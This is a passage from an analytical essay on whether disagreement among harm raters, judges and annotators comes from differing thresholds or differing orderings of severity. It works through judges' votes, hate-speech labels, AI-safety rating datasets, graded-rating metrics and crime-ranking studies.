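Courts provide a large real-world test of nesting, because several judges often vote on the same case. Researchers who study sentencing have long assumed that a judge who is stricter overall is at least as strict in every case, which they call monotonicity. Sigstad tested this assumption in *Monotonicity among Judges*, using nearly 2,900 cases from two Brazilian courts and the US Supreme Court. A case counted as a violation if a generally more lenient judge voted for a harsher outcome than a generally stricter judge did. BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026) reports violations in up to half of the cases where judges disagreed. The rate was 35% in the São Paulo appeal court, 42% in the US Supreme Court and 49% in Brazil's Superior Court, which contributed only 76 cases.

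Those figures overstate how erratic the judges were. Nine judges form 36 pairs, and a case counts as a violation if even one pair is out of order. Sigstad also tested whether the judges who voted for the harsher outcome were stricter on average than those who didn't, and this failed in only 4 to 11% of cases. One fairly typical pair of judges in São Paulo, Castro and Coelho, decided 59 cases together. Coelho was stricter in 14% of them (about eight cases) and Castro in 3% (about two). Their *H* is about 0.7, so their votes were much closer to nested than to random. McNemar's test can't establish that Coelho is the stricter judge, since a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen by chance about 11% of the time.

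Violations were much rarer between the strictest and the most lenient judge on a panel, occurring in 4.3% of cases in São Paulo and 1.1% in the US Supreme Court. When two judges' thresholds are far apart, even a fairly large disagreement about the order of cases seldom produces a violation, so these lower rates don't show that the two judges ranked cases more alike than their colleagues did.

The violations would have been hard to find if the judges had not voted on the same cases. Sigstad ignored which votes were on the same case and ran a common check of whether judges who are strict on one type of crime are also strict on others. They were, so the check missed the violations. Violations are also hard to find in a safety project that gives each rater a separate batch of responses.

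None of this shows why the votes crossed. BI Norwegian Business School gives the example of a judge who is tough on drug offences but lenient on white-collar crime, which would be an ordering disagreement like Cleo's. Votes could also cross because a judge had an off day.

### Noise near the line

A crossing pair refutes a shared ordering only if raters never slip. If two raters have the same ordering and the same threshold, and flag responses according to the Rasch rule, they still disagree most often near the threshold. They disagree half the time about a response exactly at the threshold, 39% of the time about one a point above or below it, 21% at two points and 9% at three.

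Separating their thresholds hardly changes the rate. If one rater's line moves down half a point and the other's moves up half a point, they disagree about a response midway between the lines 53% of the time instead of 50%. What changes is the direction. The stricter rater is now the one who flags in 73% of the disagreements, and this figure is the same for every response, mild or severe:

P(only the strict rater flags) / P(only the lenient rater flags) = exp(τ_lenient − τ_strict).

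The response's harm severity cancels out here, just as the threshold did when we compared one rater's labels on two responses. McNemar's test therefore still works for noisy raters who share an ordering, although detecting a small gap may take many disagreements.

Noise also creates crossing pairs. If two responses both lie exactly on a shared line, where each rater is as likely to flag a response as not, two raters will produce a crossing pair one time in eight by chance. C and D may not disagree about anything. Suppose 10 of their responses are plainly unsafe, 50 are plainly safe, and the other 40 lie exactly on a shared line. On average, both would flag 10 of the 40, neither would flag another 10, and each would flag 10 that the other didn't. Adding the plain cases gives the numbers in the table.

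Raters can be inconsistent with their own earlier judgments, especially on borderline cases. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice, six months apart. They repeated their own diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer but only 53% for atypia, the borderline category where cells look abnormal without being cancerous. If two pathologists were each that inconsistent about atypia, they would often disagree about it even with identical standards.

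### What repeated labels add

Asking raters to label the same responses again shows how much of the disagreement is noise. Suppose one rater flags a response with probability *p* and another flags it with probability *q*. Their chance of disagreeing with each other is *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). On average, the chance that each disagrees with themselves on a second try is *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*). The first figure minus the second is

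(*p* − *q*)².

If two raters disagree with each other no more than each disagrees with their own earlier labels, their labels show no sign of a lasting difference between them. In the case where C and D share a line, each would change about 20 of their 100 labels in a second round, as many as they disagree about now. If they instead had stable but different orderings, both would repeat their labels and the same 20 disagreements would remain.

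This assumes that the second judgment is independent of the first. Raters who remember their first answer will probably repeat it. They will then look more consistent than they are, and their disagreement with others will look more like a difference in standards.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement (2026)* uses repeated labels to sort disagreements about whether a statement is offensive. In its examples, two annotators label each statement twice. One consistently calls "You're being ridiculous" offensive and the other consistently calls it inoffensive, because they have different thresholds for offence. Both change their minds about "Oh, that's just perfect", which is ambiguous. Both consider sarcasm offensive, but they disagree about "Whatever you say, boss" because one of them regularly misses the sarcasm.

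Annotators who disagree over "You're being ridiculous" produce the same labels as those who disagree over the sarcastic remark. In both cases, one person says "offensive" twice and the other says "not offensive" twice. The framework distinguishes the cases by whether each label matches the annotator's own standard, which repeated labeling alone can't show. Repeated labeling also can't distinguish a difference in threshold from a difference in ordering, because both persist. It does remove noise, so any crossing pairs that remain are evidence about how raters rank harms.

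### Hate speech or merely offensive?

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) argue in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* that much of the disagreement in *HateXplain*, a well-known data set, comes from different thresholds. The data are social media posts instead of AI responses, but the task is similar. To build the data set, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab and had three crowdworkers label each one as hate speech, offensive or normal. They tried out 621 workers and kept 253. Agreement was 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, which they considered high for hate speech.

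Muhumuza and colleagues counted every post without a unanimous label as a disagreement. This included nearly half of the training posts and 950 posts in the test set. In 405 of those 950 (42.6%), the workers were split only between "hate" and "offensive". The researchers read this as a sign that people agree a post is bad but disagree about where hate speech begins.

The other 545 disagreements involve at least one vote for "normal". In 278 of them, most workers chose "normal" and someone chose "hate" or "offensive", and in the other 267 it was the reverse. If "normal" is equivalent to "safe", most of the disagreement in the test set was about whether a post was safe. The published counts don't separate disagreements between "normal" and "offensive" from those between "normal" and "hate", so we can't tell which were more common.

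Muhumuza and colleagues support their interpretation with a chi-square test, a standard check of whether rates differ between groups. Workers disagreed on 67.9% of posts labelled offensive, 50.5% of those labelled hate speech and 35.5% of those labelled normal. The test shows that these rates differ more than chance would explain, but not whether the workers had different thresholds.

Noise alone could make "offensive" the most disputed label, because it is in the middle. Suppose three workers have identical standards, but each has a 10% chance of slipping to any given neighbouring label. They can mislabel a hateful post only as "offensive", but they can mislabel an offensive post in either direction. They would then disagree on 27% of hateful posts and 49% of offensive ones.

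#### What the highlighted words show

Better evidence comes from the words workers highlighted to justify their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues measured the overlap between two workers as the number of words both highlighted divided by the number at least one highlighted. In the 405 disputes between "hate" and "offensive", overlap averaged 0.586 between workers who chose different labels and 0.568 between workers who chose the same label, and the difference was not significant. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels, which Muhumuza and colleagues call the cleanest sign of a threshold disagreement.

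Workers highlighted about 5.5 of the 23 words in a typical post. If they had picked that many at random, their overlap would have been only about 0.13. The actual overlap was higher, which suggests that they had read the posts and noticed the same things in them.

But the highlights don't record why each worker chose a label. Mathew and colleagues collected them only for posts whose majority label was hate speech or offensive, and asked workers to highlight words that could justify that label, so a worker who had voted "offensive" might have been explaining why the post was hate speech. They also couldn't always get the original worker to do the highlighting. High overlap isn't very surprising when everyone is justifying the same label, especially since many of the posts contain an obvious slur.

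Even with perfect highlights, two explanations for disagreement would remain. A worker may notice the right words but be unsure about a borderline post, labeling it "hate" one day and "offensive" the next. Or two workers may notice the same slur but disagree about whether it is worse than a threat in another post, which is an ordering disagreement.

Raters don't always agree more on which words to highlight than on which label to choose. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement in HateXplain of 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for highlighted words, which seems to fit the idea that workers see the same evidence and judge it differently. But in a Portuguese data set where two experts chose only between "offensive" and "not offensive", agreement was higher for labels (0.75) than for words (0.62). The two data sets differ in too many ways to tell what caused the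 reversal.

Some of the labels may also be mistakes. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection (2025)*, two researchers reviewed 597 test posts where a classifier disagreed with the HateXplain label. They considered 335 problematic, including posts labelled normal that insulted people for their identity. But the reviewers had their own thresholds, so some of what they counted as errors could be threshold disagreements with the workers.

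#### Three classifiers

Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three classifiers based on BERT, a small language model from 2018. The first learned from the majority labels, and the second from the proportion of votes for each label. The third had a separate output for each of the 106 workers with at least 50 training posts, and averaged these outputs to make a prediction. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority label.

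| | Majority labels | Vote proportions | Separate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on all disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on disputes between "hate" and "offensive" | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts labelled offensive | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong about "hate" or "offensive" | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

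All three classifiers did much worse on disputed posts. The one trained on majority labels was the most confident when it was wrong. This is a practical reason to keep the minority votes. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that better training methods won't solve the problem and that developers need to change how they collect labels.

The drop in accuracy doesn't show that thresholds differ, because noisy labels would also lower accuracy. When the vote is two to one, even a worker picked at random from the three matches the majority only two-thirds of the time, so a classifier has little chance of reaching 80%. The third classifier's poor results are also hard to interpret. If two workers have different thresholds, the model may learn both correctly and then lose them by averaging its outputs, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing each output with its own worker's labels would better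 test whether the model had learned individual thresholds.

#### Three labels per post

Muhumuza and colleagues also accept that three labels per post aren't enough to tell a threshold difference from noise. In a two-to-one split, the dissenting worker might have a different standard or might have misread the post, and nobody relabelled the post to check.

The data are not much better suited to looking for crossing pairs. Three labels on each of 20,148 posts give 60,444 pairs of labels, spread over 31,878 possible pairs of the 253 workers. Two workers therefore have about two posts in common on average, whereas Castro and Coelho had 59 cases in common. Some workers labelled far more posts than others, so a few pairs probably have enough overlap for a proper test.

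A simpler check would be to compare how often each worker chose "hate". The average worker labelled about 240 posts, enough to show whether some workers chose it much more often than others. If they did, and the workers saw similar mixes of posts, that would be direct evidence of different thresholds. It wouldn't show that the workers ranked the posts alike.

Muhumuza and colleagues recommend replacing "hate" and "offensive" with a scale of harm, such as 1 to 5, and predict that workers would then disagree less. They might not, since people can also differ over what counts as a 3. But the ratings would show whether two workers who disagreed over the label "hate" saw nearly the same or very different amounts of harm in a post, and whether they ranked the other posts in the same order.

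## Measuring both kinds of disagreement with graded harm ratings

A safe-or-unsafe label shows only which side of the line a response falls on. A graded rating also shows roughly how far up the scale the rater puts it, so a set of ratings gives evidence about both ordering and strictness. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo grade the six responses from 0 (harmless) to 4 (extremely harmful), and a grade of 2 or more counts as unsafe. The grades below fit their earlier rankings and labels.

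| Rater | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | r5 | r6 | Mean | Graded 2 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.33 | 67% |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.17 | 33% |
| Cleo | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.17 | 33% |

### Order and level

The usual way to compare two orderings is a rank correlation such as Kendall's tau. It goes through every pair of responses and counts the pairs that both raters put in the same order (*C*) and the pairs they put in opposite orders (*D*). Raters with only five grades often give two responses the same grade, so the common version, tau-b, adjusts for ties:

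τ = (*C* − *D*) / √((*N* − *T*₁)(*N* − *T*₂)),

where *N* is the number of pairs, and *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the numbers of pairs that each rater ties. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

| | Same order | Opposite order | Tied by at least one rater | Tau-b | Difference in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 12 | 0 | 3 | 0.89 | 1.17 |
| Ana and Cleo | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0.37 | 1.17 |
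| Ben and Cleo | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0.31 | 0 |

Ana's and Ben's mean ratings differ a lot, but they never rank a pair in opposite orders. Ben and Cleo have the same mean rating but rank in opposite orders the four pairs that compare a demeaning remark with burglary advice.

Tau still depends partly on level, though. If Ben became more lenient and graded the responses 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, he still wouldn't reverse any of Ana's pairs, but their tau would fall from 0.89 to 0.71 because he would tie more of them. If he gave everything a 0, tau would be undefined (0 divided by 0), a problem that Albano, García-Lapresta and colleagues (2022) point out in *A family of distances for preference–approvals*. A tie could mean that the rater sees no difference, or that the scale has no room to show one, so the number of reversed pairs is worth reporting next to tau.

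To measure disagreement about level, we can compare raters' mean grades or the shares of responses they grade at or above a cut. On a 0-to-4 scale, the mean equals the share graded 1 or higher, plus the share graded 2 or higher, and so on up to 4. For Ana, that is 5/6 + 4/6 + 3/6 + 2/6 = 2.33. The difference between two raters' means is therefore the sum of the differences between their shares at all four cuts, including cuts that nobody uses. If one rater grades every response 2 and another grades half of them 0 and half 4, their means are the same, but with a cut at 2 the first flags every response and the second flags half. If a project has already chosen its cut, the share at or above it is more useful than the mean.

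A difference in level still has two possible explanations. Ana may see more harm in r4 than Ben does, or she may see the same amount and be more willing to give it a 3. The ratings would be the same either way. A scale that runs from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful" also doesn't show where a rater thinks "unsafe" begins, and Ana might give a 2 to something she would allow.

Statistics that describe one item at a time can't separate ordering from level either. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose an opposition index to find items on which people take opposing views:

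index = 2 × min(*P*low, *P*high) × (1 − *P*mid).

The three *P*s are the shares of raters who use the bottom, top and middle of the scale. Ratings of 0, 0, 4 and 4 score the maximum of 1. But the two raters who gave a 0 may be lenient about everything, or they may rank this item below others that they would give a 4. We would need their ratings of other items to tell which.

### Reducing four grades to two

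When a project reduces its grades to two labels, how much the raters seem to agree depends on where the cut falls. If "unsafe" starts at 2, Ben and Cleo agree on only two of their six responses. If it starts at 1, they agree on all six, because each gives a 0 to r1 and r2 and at least a 1 to everything else. The labels then don't show that Ben and Cleo rank the responses differently.

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, reduced a scale in this way for AIMS, a data set for training safety classifiers. Six students graded user requests chosen because an ensemble of three classifiers was unsure about them. The students rated each request "completely safe", "uncertain safe", "uncertain harmful" or "completely harmful", and the team merged the two safe grades into one label and the two harmful grades into another. Cohen's kappa on the merged labels was 0.55.

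The team measured agreement on 225 requests that more than one student had judged, which gave 945 pairs of judgments. Both students chose "completely harmful" in 23.9% of the pairs and "completely safe" in 15.6%. Ferrao and colleagues write that most disagreements were between neighbouring grades rather than across the boundary between safe and harmful, and they see this as support for merging the grades. But that boundary lies between two neighbouring grades, so two students can be one step apart and still get opposite labels. If about half of the merged labels were "harmful", a kappa of 0.55 would mean that more than a fifth of the pairs had opposite labels.

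The scale also records how sure the student was, which is different from how severe the harm is. One student marked a request for an insult about someone's hairy back as "completely harmful" and a request for a comedy sketch about refugees as "uncertain harmful". The insult is clearly unkind, but few people would call it one of the worst requests a user could make. A rank correlation on AIMS would therefore compare how certain two people are that requests are harmful, and they could agree on that while disagreeing about which requests do more damage.

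### Distances between rankings with a line

Voting theorists have studied a similar problem. Brams and Sanver proposed asking voters to rank the candidates and draw a line between the acceptable and unacceptable ones, a combination they call a preference-approval. A rater's harm ordering and threshold have the same structure, with "safe" in place of "acceptable". *Measuring consensus in a preference-approval context* (Erdamar, García-Lapresta and colleagues, 2014) defines a distance between two such ballots that has two parts.

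The ranking part is the Kemeny distance. It adds 2 for every pair that the voters rank in opposite orders and 1 for every pair that only one of them ties, and then divides by the largest possible total, *n*² − *n* for *n* candidates. The approval part is the Hamming distance, which is the number of candidates that only one of the two voters accepts, divided by *n*. The overall distance is a weighted average:

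*d* = λ × *d*(ranking) + (1 − λ) × *d*(approval).

The table below applies this to the full rankings and labels of Ana, Ben and Cleo, with λ = 0.5.

| | Ranking distance | Approval distance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Ana and Cleo | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Ben and Cleo | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.47 |

The ranking distance measures only disagreement about order, since moving a rater's line doesn't affect it. The approval distance depends on both the order and the threshold. Ben and Cleo each flag two responses, so their lines are equally high in their own rankings, but their approval distance is the largest of the three because they order the responses differently. To compare how strict they are, we would have to count their flags.

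Someone also has to choose λ, and the choice can change which voters seem closest. In an example from Erdamar and colleagues, one voter approves the same candidates as a second voter but swaps the top two of four in the ranking, and ranks the candidates the same way as a third voter but approves one more. The first voter is closer to the second when λ is 0.25 (a distance of 0.04 against 0.19), but closer to the third when λ is 0.75 (0.06 against 0.13). They suggest that a moderator could set λ or the group could average its members' proposals, though members might then propose weights strategically. For diagnosing disagreement, it seems better to keep the two parts separate.

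Albano and colleagues generalise the distance by combining the two kinds of disagreement for each pair of candidates before adding up the pairs. One setting gives the 2014 distance, while others give more weight to a pair when the disagreement is all in the ranking or all in the approvals. For example, Ana and Ben put r3 and r4 in the same order but disagree on both labels. That pair counts as 0.5 under the 2014 distance and as 0.71 under a version based on straight-line distance.

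Rankings and lines must also be consistent with each other when someone combines several people's ballots. *A distance-based aggregation method for finding consensus in preference-approvals* (Albano and Romano, 2026) gives an example with seven voters and three candidates. The best shared ranking ties the first two candidates, but the best shared set of approvals includes only the first, so no line through that ranking could produce that set. The paper's algorithm searches for the closest consistent combination.

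### The two figures in *DisaBench*

The four raters in *DisaBench* seem at first to share an ordering of harms and differ in their thresholds. Their median harm ratings were between 2 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Their rankings of the twelve harm categories had a correlation of 0.99, which is what two raters would get if their rankings differed by one or two swaps of neighbouring categories. But when they labelled responses as harmful or safe, average kappa was only 0.31, and it ranged from 0.10 to 0.72 across pairs of raters.

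The correlation compares category averages, which hide much of the disagreement about single prompts. The test has 175 prompts, with about 15 in a typical category. If half of the variation in ratings came from the category and half were specific to the rater and the prompt, two raters would correlate at 0.5 on single prompts but at 0.94 on averages of 15. In this simple model, a correlation of 0.99 on averages would require about 0.87 on single prompts, so the raters probably did agree on many of them.

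But the model assumes that their differences are random, and averages would also hide systematic ones. If one rater grades three prompts in a category 1, 3 and 5 and another grades them 5, 3 and 1, they rank every pair in opposite order but give the category the same average. On single prompts, Krippendorff's alpha for harmfulness was 0.632. That figure is lower partly because alpha, unlike a rank correlation, also counts differences in level. The paper also reports that each rater's highest-rated categories matched their own experience of disability. This is hard to reconcile with almost identical rankings, unless the top categories were nearly tied.

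A bigger problem is that the two figures come from different tasks. The ratings are of prompts a user might send, while the labels are of three language models' responses. How harmful a prompt seemed explained only about 1% of the variation in whether the response was harmful. Prompts about erasure (ignoring a disability where it matters) had an average rating of 4.55 out of 5, so the raters must mostly have agreed that those prompts were bad, but kappa on the responses to them was just 0.18. Raters who rank all the prompts identically could still disagree on how to order the responses.

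The low kappa could therefore come from different thresholds, different orderings of the responses, noise, or all three. Two raters labelled each of the 525 responses, and they disagreed on 143. If one rater in a pair was stricter in nearly all their disagreements, that would suggest a threshold difference, but the paper doesn't report which rater was stricter. Outsiders can't check, because the team won't release the individual labels, to protect the raters' privacy.

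The harm rate depends heavily on how many raters must flag a response. If one flag were enough, 40% of the responses would count as harmful, compared with 13% if only the 67 that both raters flagged were counted. The team asked a fifth person to settle the disputes, and that person called 57 of the disputed responses harmful. Adding these to the 67 gave the published rate of 23.6%.

### Harm to oneself and harm to others

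Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, collected graded ratings from a much larger group. For their data set, DIVE, 637 people rated 1,000 images, each shown with the prompt that produced it. The raters came from 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. They rated both how harmful they found an image and how harmful they thought others would find it, on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful".

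Overall reliability was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers took their images from a collection of attempts to get unsafe images out of a model and favoured those on which earlier judges had split most evenly, so typical images would probably have produced more agreement. Like kappa, the reliability figure doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from ordering, level or noise.

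The group differences in level are easier to interpret because every group rated nearly all of the images. The mean ratings in the table, on a scale from 0 to 4, come from *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same project.

| Raters | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
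| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |

Every group predicted that others would find the images more harmful than they did themselves, and the groups differed less in these predictions than in their own ratings. The gap between women and men fell from 0.23 to 0.09, and the gap between Black and White raters from 0.43 to 0.20. I suspect this is because everyone was predicting the reaction of the same general public, so their own tolerance mattered less. If so, a project can make its raters look more alike just by changing whose reaction it asks about.

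None of these gaps is large. Rastogi and colleagues estimate a 0.55 probability that a woman would rate harm to self higher than a man would, where 0.5 means no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black raters over White raters and only 0.503 for the youngest generation over the oldest. Agreement within groups was also low. Among women it was 0.25, hardly better than among all raters, so most of the disagreement must be between people of the same gender. The same is true of ethnicity and age.

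The researchers also simulated relying on one group of raters. They repeatedly drew five ratings of an image from the group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and applied a cutoff to decide whether to flag the image. For each of the three types of harm, women flagged between 9 and 14 images that men passed, while women also flagged most of the images that men flagged. The two sets of flagged images are nearly nested, as we would expect if women as a group had a lower threshold but ranked the images similarly.

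The results for ethnicity are more mixed. South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged for bias 24 to 28 images that the other raters passed, and the differences were smaller or less consistent for violent and sexual images. These groups may rank bias higher relative to other harms, as Cleo does with demeaning remarks, or they may be slightly stricter about everything. Because 450 of the 1,000 images were about bias, slightly stricter raters would also flag more extra images for bias than for other harms if many of the bias images lay near the cut.

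Comparing individuals can't settle this. Each person rated about 50 of the 1,000 images, so two people from different groups had only two or three in common on average.

### Checking each grade against a reference

Mishra and colleagues developed two measures for ratings like these. Both compare each rater or group with a reference that marks every item as safe or unsafe, rather than comparing raters directly. The reference can come from trained raters who follow written guidelines or from the other crowd raters. In the second case, the researchers leave out the group they are assessing, split everyone else's ratings into safe and unsafe at 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn, and average the results.

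Suppose Dana gives each of the five grades to 20 images, and the reference marks half of the 100 images as unsafe.

| Dana's grade | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in the reference | 18 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Unsafe in the reference | 2 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| Precision | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Precision is the share of images at a given grade that the reference marks as unsafe. Monotonic precision area (MPA) measures how steadily precision rises from grade to grade. For each grade, we compare its precision with the highest precision reached up to each lower grade, and add the differences. For grade 3 this gives (0.7 − 0.1) + (0.7 − 0.2) + (0.7 − 0.5) = 1.3. If precision falls at a higher grade, some differences are negative and reduce the total. Dana's grades 1 to 4 contribute 0.1, 0.7, 1.3 and 2.5, which add up to 4.6. The largest possible total on a five-grade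 scale is 6, so her MPA is 4.6 / 6 = 0.77.

Weighted recall area (WRA) measures how well the grades separate unsafe from safe images. For each grade, we multiply the share of unsafe images that got this grade by the share of safe images that got a lower one, then add up the results. The total is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe image has a higher grade than a randomly chosen safe one. For Dana it is 0.81. The area under the ROC curve, a common measure of classifiers, is the same quantity with half credit for ties, so we would expect the two to move closely together, as they did in the researchers' data.

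Mishra and colleagues interpret a high WRA with a low MPA as agreement with the reference on broad distinctions but not on finer ones. When MPA is high and WRA is low, higher grades tend to mean more harm, but many safe and unsafe items share a grade. Mishra and colleagues also combine WRA and MPA in a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

#### Do the measures separate thresholds from orderings?

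Two more raters, Eli and Fay, grade the same images. Eli orders them as Dana does but grades each one a point lower, except for those Dana grades 0, which stay at 0. Fay uses each grade as often as Dana does but swaps Dana's 1s and 3s, so she and Dana disagree about the order.

| | Dana | Eli | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean grade | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| MPA | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| WRA | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.65 |

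MPA falls sharply for both Eli and Fay, although Eli never reverses a pair. His score drops because he merges Dana's two lowest grades and never uses the highest. If his scale had run from −1 to 3 instead of from 0 to 4, he could have kept all five groups of images apart, and both of his scores would have equalled Dana's. Both measures depend only on which images share a grade and how the grades are ordered. A threshold disagreement therefore affects MPA and WRA only if it causes a rater to merge or split grades. Comparing how high raters' grades are overall still requires the means or the shares of grades above a cutoff.

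In simulations by Mishra and colleagues, 30 artificial raters lowered a proportion of their scores of 2 or more. MPA hardly changed, while WRA and tau fell clearly. The researchers explain that the shift left the relative order mostly intact. Eli's shift had the opposite effect, with a large drop in MPA and a small one in WRA, because which measure falls depends on which grades a shift merges. The simulations therefore don't show that, in general, MPA responds to ordering and WRA to level.

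MPA also depends on how strict the reference is. If the reference marked only 10 images as unsafe and Dana gave all of them a 4, her ratings would not contradict it. Her WRA would be 0.89, but her MPA would be only 0.33, because only half of the images she gave a 4 would be unsafe, and none of the images she gave other grades would be. Comparing MPA between sets of images is therefore risky when the reference flags a different proportion of each set.

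#### Results by group

On DIVE, when trained raters provided the reference, the Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest MPA, but their WRA was similar to other groups'. When the rest of the crowd provided it, the Black groups scored lowest on both measures. How well a group seems to respond to severity therefore depends on whose ratings are used as the reference. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines may cover harms to marginalised groups better than the crowd's collective judgment does, and they warn against using low scores to exclude anyone.

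Agreement with the trained raters also varied by type of harm. The five ethnic groups had MPAs of 0.34 to 0.45 for sexual images, 0.25 to 0.31 for violent ones and 0.18 to 0.21 for bias. The researchers say this is because bias is harder to judge objectively. Part of the gap may instead arise because the trained raters flagged few bias images. In the analysis by Rastogi and colleagues, trained raters and two automatic classifiers all passed 307 of the 450 bias images but only 115 of the 300 sexual ones. However, WRA was also lower for bias than for sexual images, so the trained raters' high threshold for flagging is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

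Mishra and colleagues repeated the analysis on 107,620 online comments that Kumar and colleagues had collected in 2021, with toxicity ratings from 0 to 4. Most comments had ratings from five people. The researchers grouped raters by age, sexuality and how important religion was to them, and used the other raters as the reference. MPA was lower in groups where religion was important and in LGBTQ+ groups. Raters aged 18 to 24 had the highest combined scores, perhaps because they knew the slang and style of attack on the sites the comments came from. Kumar and colleagues had already found that religious raters gave higher toxicity ratings. That is a difference in how high they rated comments, whereas the lower MPA means that their higher ratings corresponded less well to what others considered toxic.

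A group can have low MPA even if its members order items the same way as everyone else. In DIVE, each of the 30 smallest groups supplied only about one rating per image, so a group's 1,000 or so ratings came from over 20 people who each rated about 50 images. If some were strict and others lenient, one person's 1 might represent as much harm as another's 3. The precision of the group's grades would then rise less steadily. Adjusting for each person's strictness before pooling the ratings would help rule this out.

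#### The case against tau and item response models

The researchers mainly object that a rater can score well on tau without using the scale meaningfully. In one of their simulations, raters gave a 0 to everything except very harmful items, which they graded at random from the higher grades. Tau and WRA barely changed compared with normal raters, while MPA dropped a lot. The objection is fair when ratings are compared with a safe-or-unsafe reference, because tau then mostly measures whether raters put unsafe items above safe ones. It applies less when two people's graded ratings are compared. If Ana's grades rose steadily with harm and another rater chose at random between 1 and 4, they would put many pairs of items in opposite orders, and tau would fall.

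They also object that tau gives a reversal between two almost equally harmful items the same weight as one between a mild item and a terrible one. Any method that uses only order does the same. This matters for real ratings, where many reversals are probably between nearly tied items.

Item response models estimate how severe each item is and how each rater uses the grades. Mishra and colleagues discuss one version, the graded response model, which puts everyone's perceptions on one common scale. A rater like Cleo therefore counts as a poor fit instead of as someone with a different view of harm. The researchers want to give each rater a separate perception of severity, but they also assume that a single underlying severity "monotonically influences every rater's judgment". If every rater's perception always rises with that severity, all raters must perceive the items in the same order, and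 any reversals in the ratings have to come from noise. An ordering disagreement like Cleo's conflicts with that assumption as much as with an item response model's common scale.

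## Evidence from judgments of crime, punishment and moral wrong

Psychologists and legal scholars have often asked people to rank wrongs and to say how strongly to respond to each one. Their studies help show whether people judging wrongdoing in general often disagree as Ana and Ben do, with the same order but a different level.

### Ranking twenty-four crimes

Critics of punishing offenders as they deserve have long argued that people disagree about what offenders deserve. Robinson and Kurzban (2007), in *Concordance & Conflict in Intuitions of Justice*, tested this by asking people to rank 24 short descriptions of crimes by how much punishment the offender, John, deserved. In one of the mildest, John takes two pies home from an all-you-can-eat buffet, and in one of the worst, he kidnaps, tortures and strangles a child.

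The rankings were very similar. Kendall's *W* measures agreement among several rankings, from 0 for none to 1 for identical rankings. *The Origins of Shared Intuitions of Justice* (Jones, Robinson and Kurzban, 2007) gives a *W* of 0.95 for the 24 crimes, while *Putting Desert in Its Place* (Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein, 2013) cites 0.88. By comparison, *W* was about 0.52 when travel magazine readers ranked eight destinations and 0.095 when economists ranked 20 economics journals.

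In a large sample, *W* nearly equals the average rank correlation between two people, so it describes agreement between individuals. But it also depends on how different the cases are. Suppose everyone sorted the 24 crimes into the same three ranked groups of eight (say thefts, assaults and killings) and then ordered the crimes within each group at random. *W* would still be about 0.89, although two people would disagree on average about the order of 42 of the 276 pairs. With four groups of six, *W* would be 0.94.

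Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein's own experiment included closer cases. They showed 12 of the 24 crimes to 530 people online as six pairs of neighbours in the ranking, and 264 of these people read the original descriptions. *W* for the 12 crimes was 0.836, and in each pair between 75% and 94% of people picked the same crime as deserving more punishment. When 94% pick the same crime, two people chosen at random agree 89% of the time. When 75% do, as with the theft of a drill and the theft of a microwave, they agree only 62.5% of the time, which is nearly as low as the agreement between BeaverTails workers who compared responses.

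The other 266 people read an extra fact about one crime in each pair, and the majority judgment reversed in three of the six pairs. Only 25% of the first group thought the drill thief deserved more punishment than the microwave thief, but 81% of the second group did after reading that the drill thief had already served time for a similar theft. Judgments of the pairs about killings hardly changed. *W* for the second group was 0.816, so its members agreed with each other about as much as the first group had, but on a different ranking. A ranking by deserved punishment can therefore depend on much more than harm.

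### Agreement on order, disagreement on sentences

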